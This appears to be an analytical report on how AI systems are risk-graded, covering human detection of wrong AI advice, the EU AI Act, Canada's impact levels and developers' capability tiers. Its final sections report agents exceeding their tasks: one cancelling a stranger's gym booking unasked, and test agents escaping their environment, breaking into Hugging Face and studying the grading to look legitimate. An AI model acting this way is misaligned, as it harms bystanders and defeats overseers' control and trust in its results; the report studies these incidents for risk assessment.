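This task suited human checking because a date in a court file either matches the complaint or doesn't, and finding the right page takes longer than reading it. The students also had ten minutes per case, while the court's lawyers average about four. Even so, students with the AI found only 12 of 19 defects in the debtor's address, compared with 13 for students without it.

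The overall benefit of an AI can be large even when c is low. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who saw an AI's diagnosis corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. This is a good reason to use the AI, but it doesn't justify assuring it less, because most of the benefit comes from the AI being right.

Most of this evidence is medical, but *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It compared four groups of 23 people, mostly engineering students, and one of the groups had an AI adviser. The comparison cannot be used to estimate c for plant operators because the groups differed in the support they received, not in whether the advice was right.

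### Designs that helped

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance, according to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance on a face-matching task fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and it calls the evidence for this method preliminary. The trials above are consistent with a limited benefit. The trauma clinicians had usually answered before the recommendation appeared, and almost none of them gave up a right answer. The dermatology doctors always answered first, yet they gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. Answering first preserves what people already know, but it can't supply the right answer to someone who started with the wrong one.

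Another approach is to withhold the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts, on questions where the AI was unsure. Showing the AI's judgement improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Showing just the evidence the AI had found, with search results, was the only form of help that improved accuracy in the first case without reducing it in the second. Withholding the verdict may be worth doing for a function whose errors could kill, although the AI still selects the evidence.

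A third design adds a warning light. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a medical benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The score covers all six cases, so it does not show how many errors they caught. The light is a second automatic safeguard, and it will tend to stay green when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. Engineers could measure how often that happens before giving the doctor any credit for noticing a red light.

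Explanations have been less effective. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### When practice with AI weakens the safeguard

Someone who rarely works without an AI may lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, these doctors would also be less likely to spot a growth that the AI missed.

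People can also pick up an AI's mistakes and repeat them without it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants sorted simple patterns of dark and light cells, and an AI gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. People who used the AI without a warning about its errors misclassified 35% of those patterns, compared with 4% for people working alone. In a second phase without the AI, the unwarned group still got 24% wrong, compared with 15% for people who had been told that the AI could err and 6% for those who had never used it.

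### Separating failure from harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, build these ideas into a general formula, which they published in February 2026 and call a Bayesian framework:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI fails on a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure becomes harm when the system has automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. If every uncaught error does harm, P(H | F, A) for an adviser is 1 − c. The formula is useful because it separates two ways of reducing risk. A developer can make the AI fail less often, or the organisation using it can stop more failures before they do harm.

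Automation is a score from 0 to 1 with three parts: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect a failure. The highest of the three sets the level, because one weak point is enough to let a failure through.

Srivastava and Sah's worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures do harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, they assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures, which cuts the loss to $225,000. If the reviewers caught only a third, as the dermatology doctors did, the loss would be about $1 million. Review would still be worth the $100,000 a month it costs, but it would reduce the loss by only about a quarter as much.

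The 85% is an assumption with no data behind it. The link between automation and harm is also unsettled. On their scale, a system whose decisions a person must approve scores at least 0.5, but the example gives the lender's reviewed system 0.1. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to future work and describe what it would need:

- more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with little automation
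- experts' ratings of how automated each system was
- the number of systems in use, so that counts of incidents can become rates
- records of near misses, in which someone caught the failure in time
- a common scale for financial loss, injury and other harm

The most important gap for grading advice is the lack of data on near misses, because nobody can calculate c without it. An incident database contains the wrong prescriptions that reached patients, but not the ones a pharmacist stopped.

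The formula also assumes that automation does not affect how often the AI fails, and that harm occurs only when the AI fails. Both assumptions need testing. The second does not hold when a person rejects correct advice, as happened in more than half of the final errors in the dermatology trial.

### What short trials cannot measure

In the trials with planted errors, between a quarter and half of the recommendations were usually wrong, because researchers need that many errors to get results from a few dozen busy professionals. But an adviser good enough for a safety function might be wrong once in a thousand cases, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) lists this "low-prevalence effect" among the limits of its own tests of reviewing. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images for a tool missed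 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If checking advice works the same way, a c of 0.93 in a trial could become 0.7 in use, and the trial would support lowering the grade by one level when the real figure did not.

Short sessions probably have the same effect. The dermatology doctors finished in half an hour and the intensive care doctors in about an hour, so neither group had time to lose skill or to become complacent after months of good advice.

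Laboratory studies may understate how often people catch wrong advice at work. A wrong answer in these studies harmed nobody, so participants may have checked less carefully than they would for a real patient. Real work can also provide help that a trial forbids, such as a colleague, another test or a second look an hour later. On the other hand, real wards have interruptions, which can make errors easier to miss. No fixed correction can therefore turn a laboratory figure into a workplace figure.

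A company that wants credit for human response should measure c in the setting where people will use the adviser. Catching 29 wrong recommendations in a row gives 95% confidence that c is above 0.9, provided the cases are a fair sample. Showing that c is above 0.99 with the same confidence takes 299 catches in a row. With one natural error in a thousand cases, even the smaller test would take about 29,000 cases. Companies could shorten the test by occasionally inserting a known error into ordinary work and revealing it before anyone acted on it. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice.

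## AI rules: the EU's high-risk class and Canada's four impact levels

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes almost no account of whether people would catch a system's errors when it determines which AI systems are "high-risk". Few organisations have measured how often their staff catch wrong advice, and a law that covers every industry cannot be delayed until they do. The Canadian government's rules for its own automated decisions also cover software that only assists an official, but they use four impact levels instead of the EU's single high-risk class.

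The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most AI unregulated. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, control the quality of the data, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

### Two routes into the class

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety laws require an outside body to assess before sale, or a safety component of one. These laws cover lifts, toys, pressure equipment, medical devices and many other products, and require outside assessment for the riskier ones. Some of the laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow official standards. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), choosing that procedure does not take the AI out of the class.

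This route uses the grades set by older laws. Medical software in class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body, so an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis would be high-risk. Class I software does not need this assessment, so if the proposed change to Rule 11 moved an AI adviser down to class I, the adviser would stop being high-risk by this route. In a few industries, including aviation, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to sector rules such as those EASA is writing.

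The other route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The listed uses include selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit, assessing claims for public benefits and helping officials examine visa applications. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under set conditions.

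A listed use can be classified without assessing how much harm a failure of the particular system could do. The European Commission writes that only the system's intended purpose matters and that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A developer therefore can't use an approval button to avoid the requirements for systems in the high-risk class, which include providing human oversight.

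Developers might describe a system's intended purpose vaguely to avoid the high-risk class. Under the draft, if a developer markets a general-purpose AI system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the system ranking job applicants. This is stricter than the medical device rules, which may not cover a chatbot that its developer never offered for medical use. A company that turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the developer's obligations.

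### What counts as a safety component

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose.

For the first test, the European Commission gives examples of several kinds of safety function:

| Safety function | Example |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm | AI that stops a system from starting up if it behaves abnormally |
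| Limiting harm | AI that triggers a safe stop when conditions become dangerous |
| Detecting faults | AI that finds worn parts whose failure could hurt someone |
| Supervising another safety function | AI that uses sensors to check, in real time, a component that performs a safety function |

The detector of worn parts may do no more than tell a technician what to replace, so advisory functions can meet this test.

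The second test covers AI that its developer considers unrelated to safety. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system adjusts a household gas appliance to burn fuel more efficiently. If the system's failure could produce carbon monoxide, it is a safety component. An AI system that only schedules the heating is not, because the worst result of its failure is a cold house or a high bill. ISO and IEC's usage level C covers similar systems.

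The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The definition now excludes AI that serves only "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, convenience, performance or quality control. But under the next paragraph of the amendment, it still includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An advisory display that could give a pilot a false altitude would therefore be a safety component even if its developer called it user assistance.

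The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, which it published on 19 May 2026, before the amendment. *Draft high risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), reported that the Commission would take comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

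### Roads, water and gas

The list includes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's draft would include only AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only where a government has formally identified the operator as critical. It would exclude AI that is merely "supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". Anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This gives credit for an independent safeguard, which is easier to test than a person's vigilance.

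The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It counts AI that detects worn parts as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. But it excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines, reasoning that other safeguards would still work. It includes AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, although it describes this AI as an additional safeguard that is not needed to manage the bridge. It also includes a translation tool for drivers and control-centre staff, which only supplies information.

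Suppose a gas company uses an AI tool's advice to postpone tests of its shutdown valves, the practice that worried DNV. The company could find an example in the draft to support either classifying the tool as high-risk or excluding it. The exclusion makes sense only while the company keeps its ordinary test schedule, so a tool that replaces some of the tests belongs in the high-risk class. The amended Act supports this reading, since it covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety even if protecting the pipeline is not its purpose.

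### The exemption for tasks that do not sway a decision

A developer can take a system with a listed use out of the class if the system does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates as follows:

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents in fixed folders | Labels documents as useful or less useful |
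| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in the finished work | Offers a substantially different solution |
| Detects departures from past decisions | Compares completed benefit decisions with earlier ones, for a person to review | Proposes a new assessment of the case |
| Preparatory task | Finds the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

In the Commission's reading, the EU exemption for preparatory tasks can cover AI that supplies general information, such as a list of relevant laws, but not AI that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation. The Commission holds that such output plays a decisive role, even if an official has a week to check it. American law can exempt software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient if a doctor can review the basis for its advice. The military's "influential" category covers information that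 a person need not act on, but only where a failure could do no more than marginal harm. The EU exemption has no such limit on severity, and the Commission states that nobody has to assess a system's risk separately once it meets one of the exemption's conditions.

The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* gives some support for separating information from recommendations. But information can also mislead. If a legal search tool leaves out the one provision that entitles a disabled applicant to extra money, the official may refuse the claim without seeing a recommendation. A developer could still argue that the tool falls under the exemption for preparatory tasks. The Commission wants that exemption read narrowly, and it should probably apply the narrow reading to search tools whose omissions an official cannot practically notice.

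The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions could meet the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Customs software that assesses the risk of a shipment from its route and contents does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

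The draft also prevents developers from splitting a high-risk system into exempt parts. If one module extracts facts from job applications, another compares them and a third writes a summary for a manager, the Commission would classify the three together. The same rule applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. EASA forbids developers to lower the assurance level of items inside an AI component for a similar reason.

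Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see that reasoning. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed ending the registration requirement. The final law kept it in a shorter form, which was the better choice because authorities would struggle to question exemptions they didn't know about.

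The exemption applies only to listed uses, so a safety component of a regulated product remains in the high-risk class even if its task is narrow or preparatory.

### The dates now in force

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have tied the start to the availability of technical standards, which were late. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Under the amendment by the European Union, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the requirements apply from

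- 2 December 2027 for listed uses
- 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The same amendment moved machinery into the group of industries with their own rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, AI that stops a factory robot when someone enters its cell is formally a safety component, but the Act's requirements do not apply to it directly.

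The delay will be useful only if the standards are published. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. A developer who follows such a standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. Without the other standards, developers know which subjects their evidence must cover but have little official guidance on how much evidence is enough.

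Systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a company can keep selling new copies of the same model. However, developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is practical because nobody can rebuild every existing system at once, but it also gives a company a reason to launch early and then avoid design changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

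### A threshold instead of a ladder

Like an assurance level, the high-risk class determines whether developers must produce evidence, but the Act does not divide the class into levels comparable to DAL C and DAL A, or SIL 1 and SIL 3. Software that marks entrance exams and AI that monitors pressure in a city's drinking water face the same set of requirements. Developers of both must analyse their system's risks, and the water system should need more safeguards, but the Act provides no scale for deciding how much more. It adjusts quality management requirements to the size of the company, provided the company keeps the necessary rigour, but not to the number of people a failure could hurt.

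The high-risk class also covers harm that engineers' schemes leave out. If software wrongly rejects qualified women for jobs, an aviation assessor would assign it level E, meaning no safety effect, because nobody is injured and no equipment breaks. The EU counts such rejections as harm to fundamental rights, along with wrongful suspicion by the police and unfair refusal of benefits.

Such harms are one of the better reasons for having a single class. Most people would agree with analysts who rank a death above a broken arm, but it is much harder to say how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one wrongful arrest, or to set a tolerable frequency for either. A severity scale covering all these harms would look precise but hide political choices in its numbers, whereas legislators make those choices openly when they write a list.

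A list also offers legal certainty. A company that plans to sell credit-scoring software can see before writing any code that the software will be high-risk, and the answer is the same in every EU country. Nobody can lower the classification by making hopeful assumptions about the system's users, as Boeing did when it graded MCAS.

The draft's examples of predictive maintenance show that the certainty has limits. The list also misses some dangerous uses. It omits chemical plants, so an AI system that advises reactor operators is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product, such as certain pressure equipment. Software that ranks applicants for a weekend job in a shop is always high-risk, because ranking people involves profiling them. An engineer who graded both systems by severity would demand far more evidence for the reactor system.

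A single threshold also gives developers near it a strong reason to dispute their classification, because falling just outside it frees them from every requirement. With four or five levels, a borderline decision changes the amount of work by only one step, so they have less to gain from disputing it.

The EU's list is a sensible way to decide which systems need any evidence, particularly where the harm is to people's rights, but a poor way to decide how much evidence each system needs. The EU could keep the list and add levels within the high-risk class for systems that can cause physical harm, where engineers already know how to rank the consequences.

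### How Canada assigns its levels

Canada uses four impact levels to grade systems that could cause a similar mixture of harms. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and revised in June 2025, applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions about people or businesses. It does not apply to private companies or national security systems. The directive defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. A tool that recommends refusing a permit is therefore covered, even if an official signs every refusal. Simple rule-based software is covered too.

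The four levels rest on how severe the impact of a decision is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The impact may be on rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests or the environment. The main differences in what the levels require are:

| Level | Typical impact | Outside experts who review the system | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Software may decide | No special approval |
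| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one | Software may decide | No special approval |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | At least one | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must test their data for bias, monitor the results and give people a way to challenge a decision. From level III they must also send an explanation with each refusal, train the staff who use the system and have a backup plan in case it becomes unavailable.

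A department finds its system's impact level by filling in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and it publishes the result. Each answer about risk adds points. Some questions are about the severity, duration and reversibility of the impact. Others cover whether the people affected are especially vulnerable, whether the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain, and where the data come from. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score. Scores up to 25% give level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

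A second set of questions covers safeguards, such as consultation, data quality checks and ways for staff to override the system. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for these, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the raw score. Suppose a system has a raw score of 85%, which is level IV. With the deduction, its score is

85% × 0.85 ≈ 72%

which is level III. The department then needs one outside expert instead of two, and its own head can approve the system without going to the Treasury Board. The possible harm to the people affected is the same.

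The deduction rewards good practice, and its size is capped, just as the process industry limits the credit for an operator's response. But the department gets it for reporting that safeguards exist, whereas analysts using IEC 61508 have to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

A more serious problem is that adding up points lets low scores in some areas offset a severe impact. An aircraft function gets its level from the worst effect of its failure, regardless of the project's other features. In the Canadian questionnaire, a decision with irreversible consequences can get a lower total because its algorithm is simple and transparent and uses little personal data. Such a decision would fit the directive's description of level IV, but its score might not reach that level. A rule assigning at least level III to any irreversible and very severe impact would fix this without changing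 the rest of the questionnaire.

Canada's levels also differ from most engineering grades in the evidence they require. They determine who reviews the system, who approves it and what the public learns, but they set no limit on how often it may be wrong. At levels III and IV the main safeguard is a human decision-maker, yet the directive does not require testing how often that person rejects wrong advice. The experiments on doctors suggest that it should. At least the human decision is a requirement of the high levels and not a reason to assign a lower one, as it can be in the American military's matrix.

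Departments do their own assessments, and compliance has been uneven. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools used by Canadian government bodies, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools may fall outside the directive because they do not contribute to administrative decisions or because they predate its requirements. A public register of exemptions like the EU's would help outsiders tell which tools are exempt.

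### Sorting visitor visas

In January 2022 Canada's immigration department published its assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The system combines models trained on officers' past decisions with rules that experienced officers wrote. It picks out routine applications and automatically finds those applicants eligible. An officer still checks each of these applicants for other reasons to refuse entry, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. All other applications go to an officer for a full review. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

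The questionnaire put the system at level II. This seems reasonable for its direct effects, because a traveller the software doesn't approve gets the ordinary review and can apply again if an officer refuses. Level II would have allowed the software to make the whole decision, so the department kept more human involvement than it had to.

The sorting carries the less visible risk. If officers in the past approved few applicants from some group, the models may learn to leave that group out of the fast queue, and its members will wait longer even when they are eligible. An officer who knows that the software did not classify an application as routine might also read it more sceptically. Neither error would appear as a wrong refusal by the software. To detect them, the department would have to compare waiting times and refusal rates between similar applicants with and without the software's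 sorting.

In the EU, a system like this would be high-risk. Helping officials examine visa applications is a listed use, and finding an applicant eligible is an evaluation of the case. The exemption would not apply in any event, since the software judges people's circumstances from their personal data. Only a much more limited tool, such as one that files documents in folders, could qualify for it.

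Software that advised on asylum claims would be in the same EU class as the visa system and face the same requirements. On the Canadian scale it should be level III or IV, because an error could send someone back to torture or death, which no later appeal can reverse.

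## AI developers' capability tiers and agents that exceed their task

Canada and the EU both classify an AI system by its intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot classify it this way, because customers choose the uses after the model is finished. The leading developers therefore give the model itself a capability tier, based on what it can do in any job. Unlike an assurance level, which rises with the harm that could result from software failing at its task, a capability tier rises with the harm that could result from a model succeeding at something dangerous, such as helping to make a weapon.

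### How three developers set their tiers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, which OpenAI is rewriting. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| Developer | What triggers a tier | What follows | Who decides |
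|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could help make chemical or biological weapons, sabotage organisations that rely on it, or automate AI research | Filters on dangerous requests, security against theft, monitoring, published risk reports | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | In biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the model significantly increases an existing danger (High) or creates a new kind (Critical) | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
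| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a "critical capability level", for example in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research | Security against theft, and a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |

To find a model's tier, developers try to get the most dangerous performance they can out of it. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability because someone may later find a way to get better performance from it.

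Even so, some thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

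Until February 2026, Anthropic attached a fixed list of controls to each of its AI Safety Levels and committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It now recommends what the whole industry should do at each threshold, but says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations if other developers do not, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than apply a fixed list of controls. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through goals of their own. These include claims that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that Anthropic has considered enough threats.

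This resembles the assurance case that Adler and Klaes would use instead of the SIL tables, and it likewise suits a technology whose best controls keep changing. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's argument, whereas a regulator usually judges an aircraft maker's. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on other developers' models being just as risky. The policy requires an outside reviewer only if the trust asks for one, or if a model passes the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide whether such arguments are adequate.

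### The first model graded Critical

OpenAI first used its top capability tier, Critical, in September 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that a new model, Astra, met this threshold after experts tested it on a hardened browser and operating system.

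Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that tier. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after other models broke out of a test, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first, and added monitors that can stop unauthorised activity. The monitoring during training adds about 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The top tier allows a release, just as level A allows an attitude display, and OpenAI released the model broadly on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

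Some of the evidence is numerical. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure rate of 8.5% would be in the SIL 1 band if refusal were the only safeguard and attackers tried once. But attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

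1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

OpenAI relies on further layers, such as automatic filters and monitoring of high-risk accounts, to stop the rest. These layers add less protection if one trick can defeat several of them, just as a second sensor on a reactor adds less if one fault can disable both.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it when its task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even 300 tests without an attempt would show only that the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. That limit would apply outside tests only if the model behaves the same way there.

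The timing of the rewrite is a weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, and two weeks later it declared the model safe enough to release. OpenAI was therefore deciding what a Critical model needed while a suspected one was waiting for release. Engineers fix the requirements for level A before they know which product must meet them, so that a finished product cannot influence the standard.

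### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act uses a trigger that needs no test of what the model can do. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For most language models, a good estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

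where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and stays just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it goes over.

The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and how many businesses use it. Developers of models in this class must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

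Computing power is easy to measure, and developers can predict it before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger because better methods let newer models do more with less computing. The computing threshold therefore works best for deciding which developers must examine their models closely. The EU's code of practice leaves developers to define more detailed risk tiers, so their own frameworks still matter. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices, which are based on its Preparedness Framework, fit the code and Californian law.

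### One model, two jobs

Suppose a chemical company buys access to a model that its developer has graded Critical in cybersecurity. The head office uses it to summarise meeting minutes, and a plant uses it to operate a pump that cools a reactor. The model's tier is Critical in both jobs. An analyst using IEC 61508 would give the summaries no SIL, but the pump's control might need SIL 3 if a stopped pump could burst the reactor and no other safeguard existed.

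The tier is almost no help in deciding whether to trust the model with the pump, because the developer tested whether the model could break into computers, not whether it would misread a flow meter. A weaker model that falls below every threshold might control the pump worse. The tiers also concern much larger harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so a burst reactor that killed five workers would fall far below that threshold.

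The developers take some account of how a model is used. OpenAI judges safeguards separately for each deployment, and restricted permissions can count as a safeguard. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how heavily people rely on the AI and how much access it has to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold when it helps to train its successor but not when it summarises minutes. This part of Anthropic's policy is closest to an engineer's grading by function, although it covers only sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe.

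### Assessing each use separately

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that assessors should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, rather than try to certify the model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities similarly approve particular aircraft designs rather than a "generic" vehicle for all purposes.

Engineers cannot simply apply their existing methods to each use of a learned model. They need to set a tolerable risk for each hazard, but the model can fail in new and unpredictable ways whose frequency nobody can calculate. They also build confidence in conventional software with techniques such as code analysis and mathematical proof, but most of these do not work for learned models. A rigorous development process also provides less evidence that a learned model is safe, because its design determines how it learns, not what it learns.

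As a remedy, Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, a written description of the conditions a system is designed for, such as motorways in clear weather. A car that is safe in those conditions may not be safe on city streets or in snow. For AI, the description would cover the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups of people it might treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. Analysts would then look for hazards in combinations of these and rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, with an adapted version of the American military's risk table.

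The method works quite well on the chemical company. When the AI writes minutes, it takes in confidential transcripts and produces text that managers read, and a summary might omit a decision, blame the wrong person or reveal a secret. When it controls the pump, it takes in sensor readings and issues commands, and the hazards include stopping the pump or running it dry. The two uses rightly get different grades. But the analyst cannot estimate the likelihood of these hazards with any confidence, and Khlaaf leaves that problem to future research, so in practice the grade would rest mainly on severity.

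A chatbot for the general public is harder to assess because its users keep finding new uses for it. The developer can assess the most common uses, and Khlaaf's approach rightly gives no assurance about the others, but users can still try them. An AI agent adds another difficulty because it may go beyond its assigned use without any user asking it to.

### When the task does not bound the harm

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount how an Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the front. The user had not told it to do this and immediately asked it to undo the change, but the agent could not restore the booking.

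An analyst grading "manage my gym bookings" would have considered the risk of the agent booking the wrong class, booking the wrong day or making no booking, each of which would slightly harm only the user. The analyst would not have considered the harm the agent caused by cancelling a stranger's place, because the agent did this by pursuing the task too effectively, not by failing at it.

In a more serious case, OpenAI gave agents cybersecurity exercises in which each agent was supposed to break into a particular test program and retrieve a secret code. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio report that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the grading worked and make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed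 them to target Hugging Face.

An agent that exceeds its task should be graded by the worst harm it could credibly cause, even if it does little damage. Suppose an agent asked to look up public health statistics got into a national health system's database of patient records but copied nothing important. Analysts would still base its grade on the serious harm that access to those records could cause.

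The gym and Hugging Face incidents are the best argument for grading the model rather than its function. Function-based grading assumes that the assigned function limits the harm. That was true of MCAS, which could only move the stabiliser, whatever went wrong. An agent with a password and an internet connection has no such limit. Capability tiers partly measure an agent's ability to find unexpected routes to a goal, and that ability may be a better guide to the possible harm than the assigned function.

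The evidence does not show how often agents exceed their tasks. The Hugging Face agents were doing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, which made an attack much more likely. The gym booking was an ordinary task, but nobody has published a count of similar tasks that agents completed without trouble. An analyst assessing severe harm can still conclude, without knowing the rate, that an agent's job description does not limit the harm it could cause.

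### Grading an agent by its reach

Safety engineers can answer this argument and keep their method by grading an agent on everything its permissions let it reach, whatever its assigned task. Nuclear designers already give a computer the class of the most important function it performs, and an agent would similarly get the grade of the most important function it could affect.

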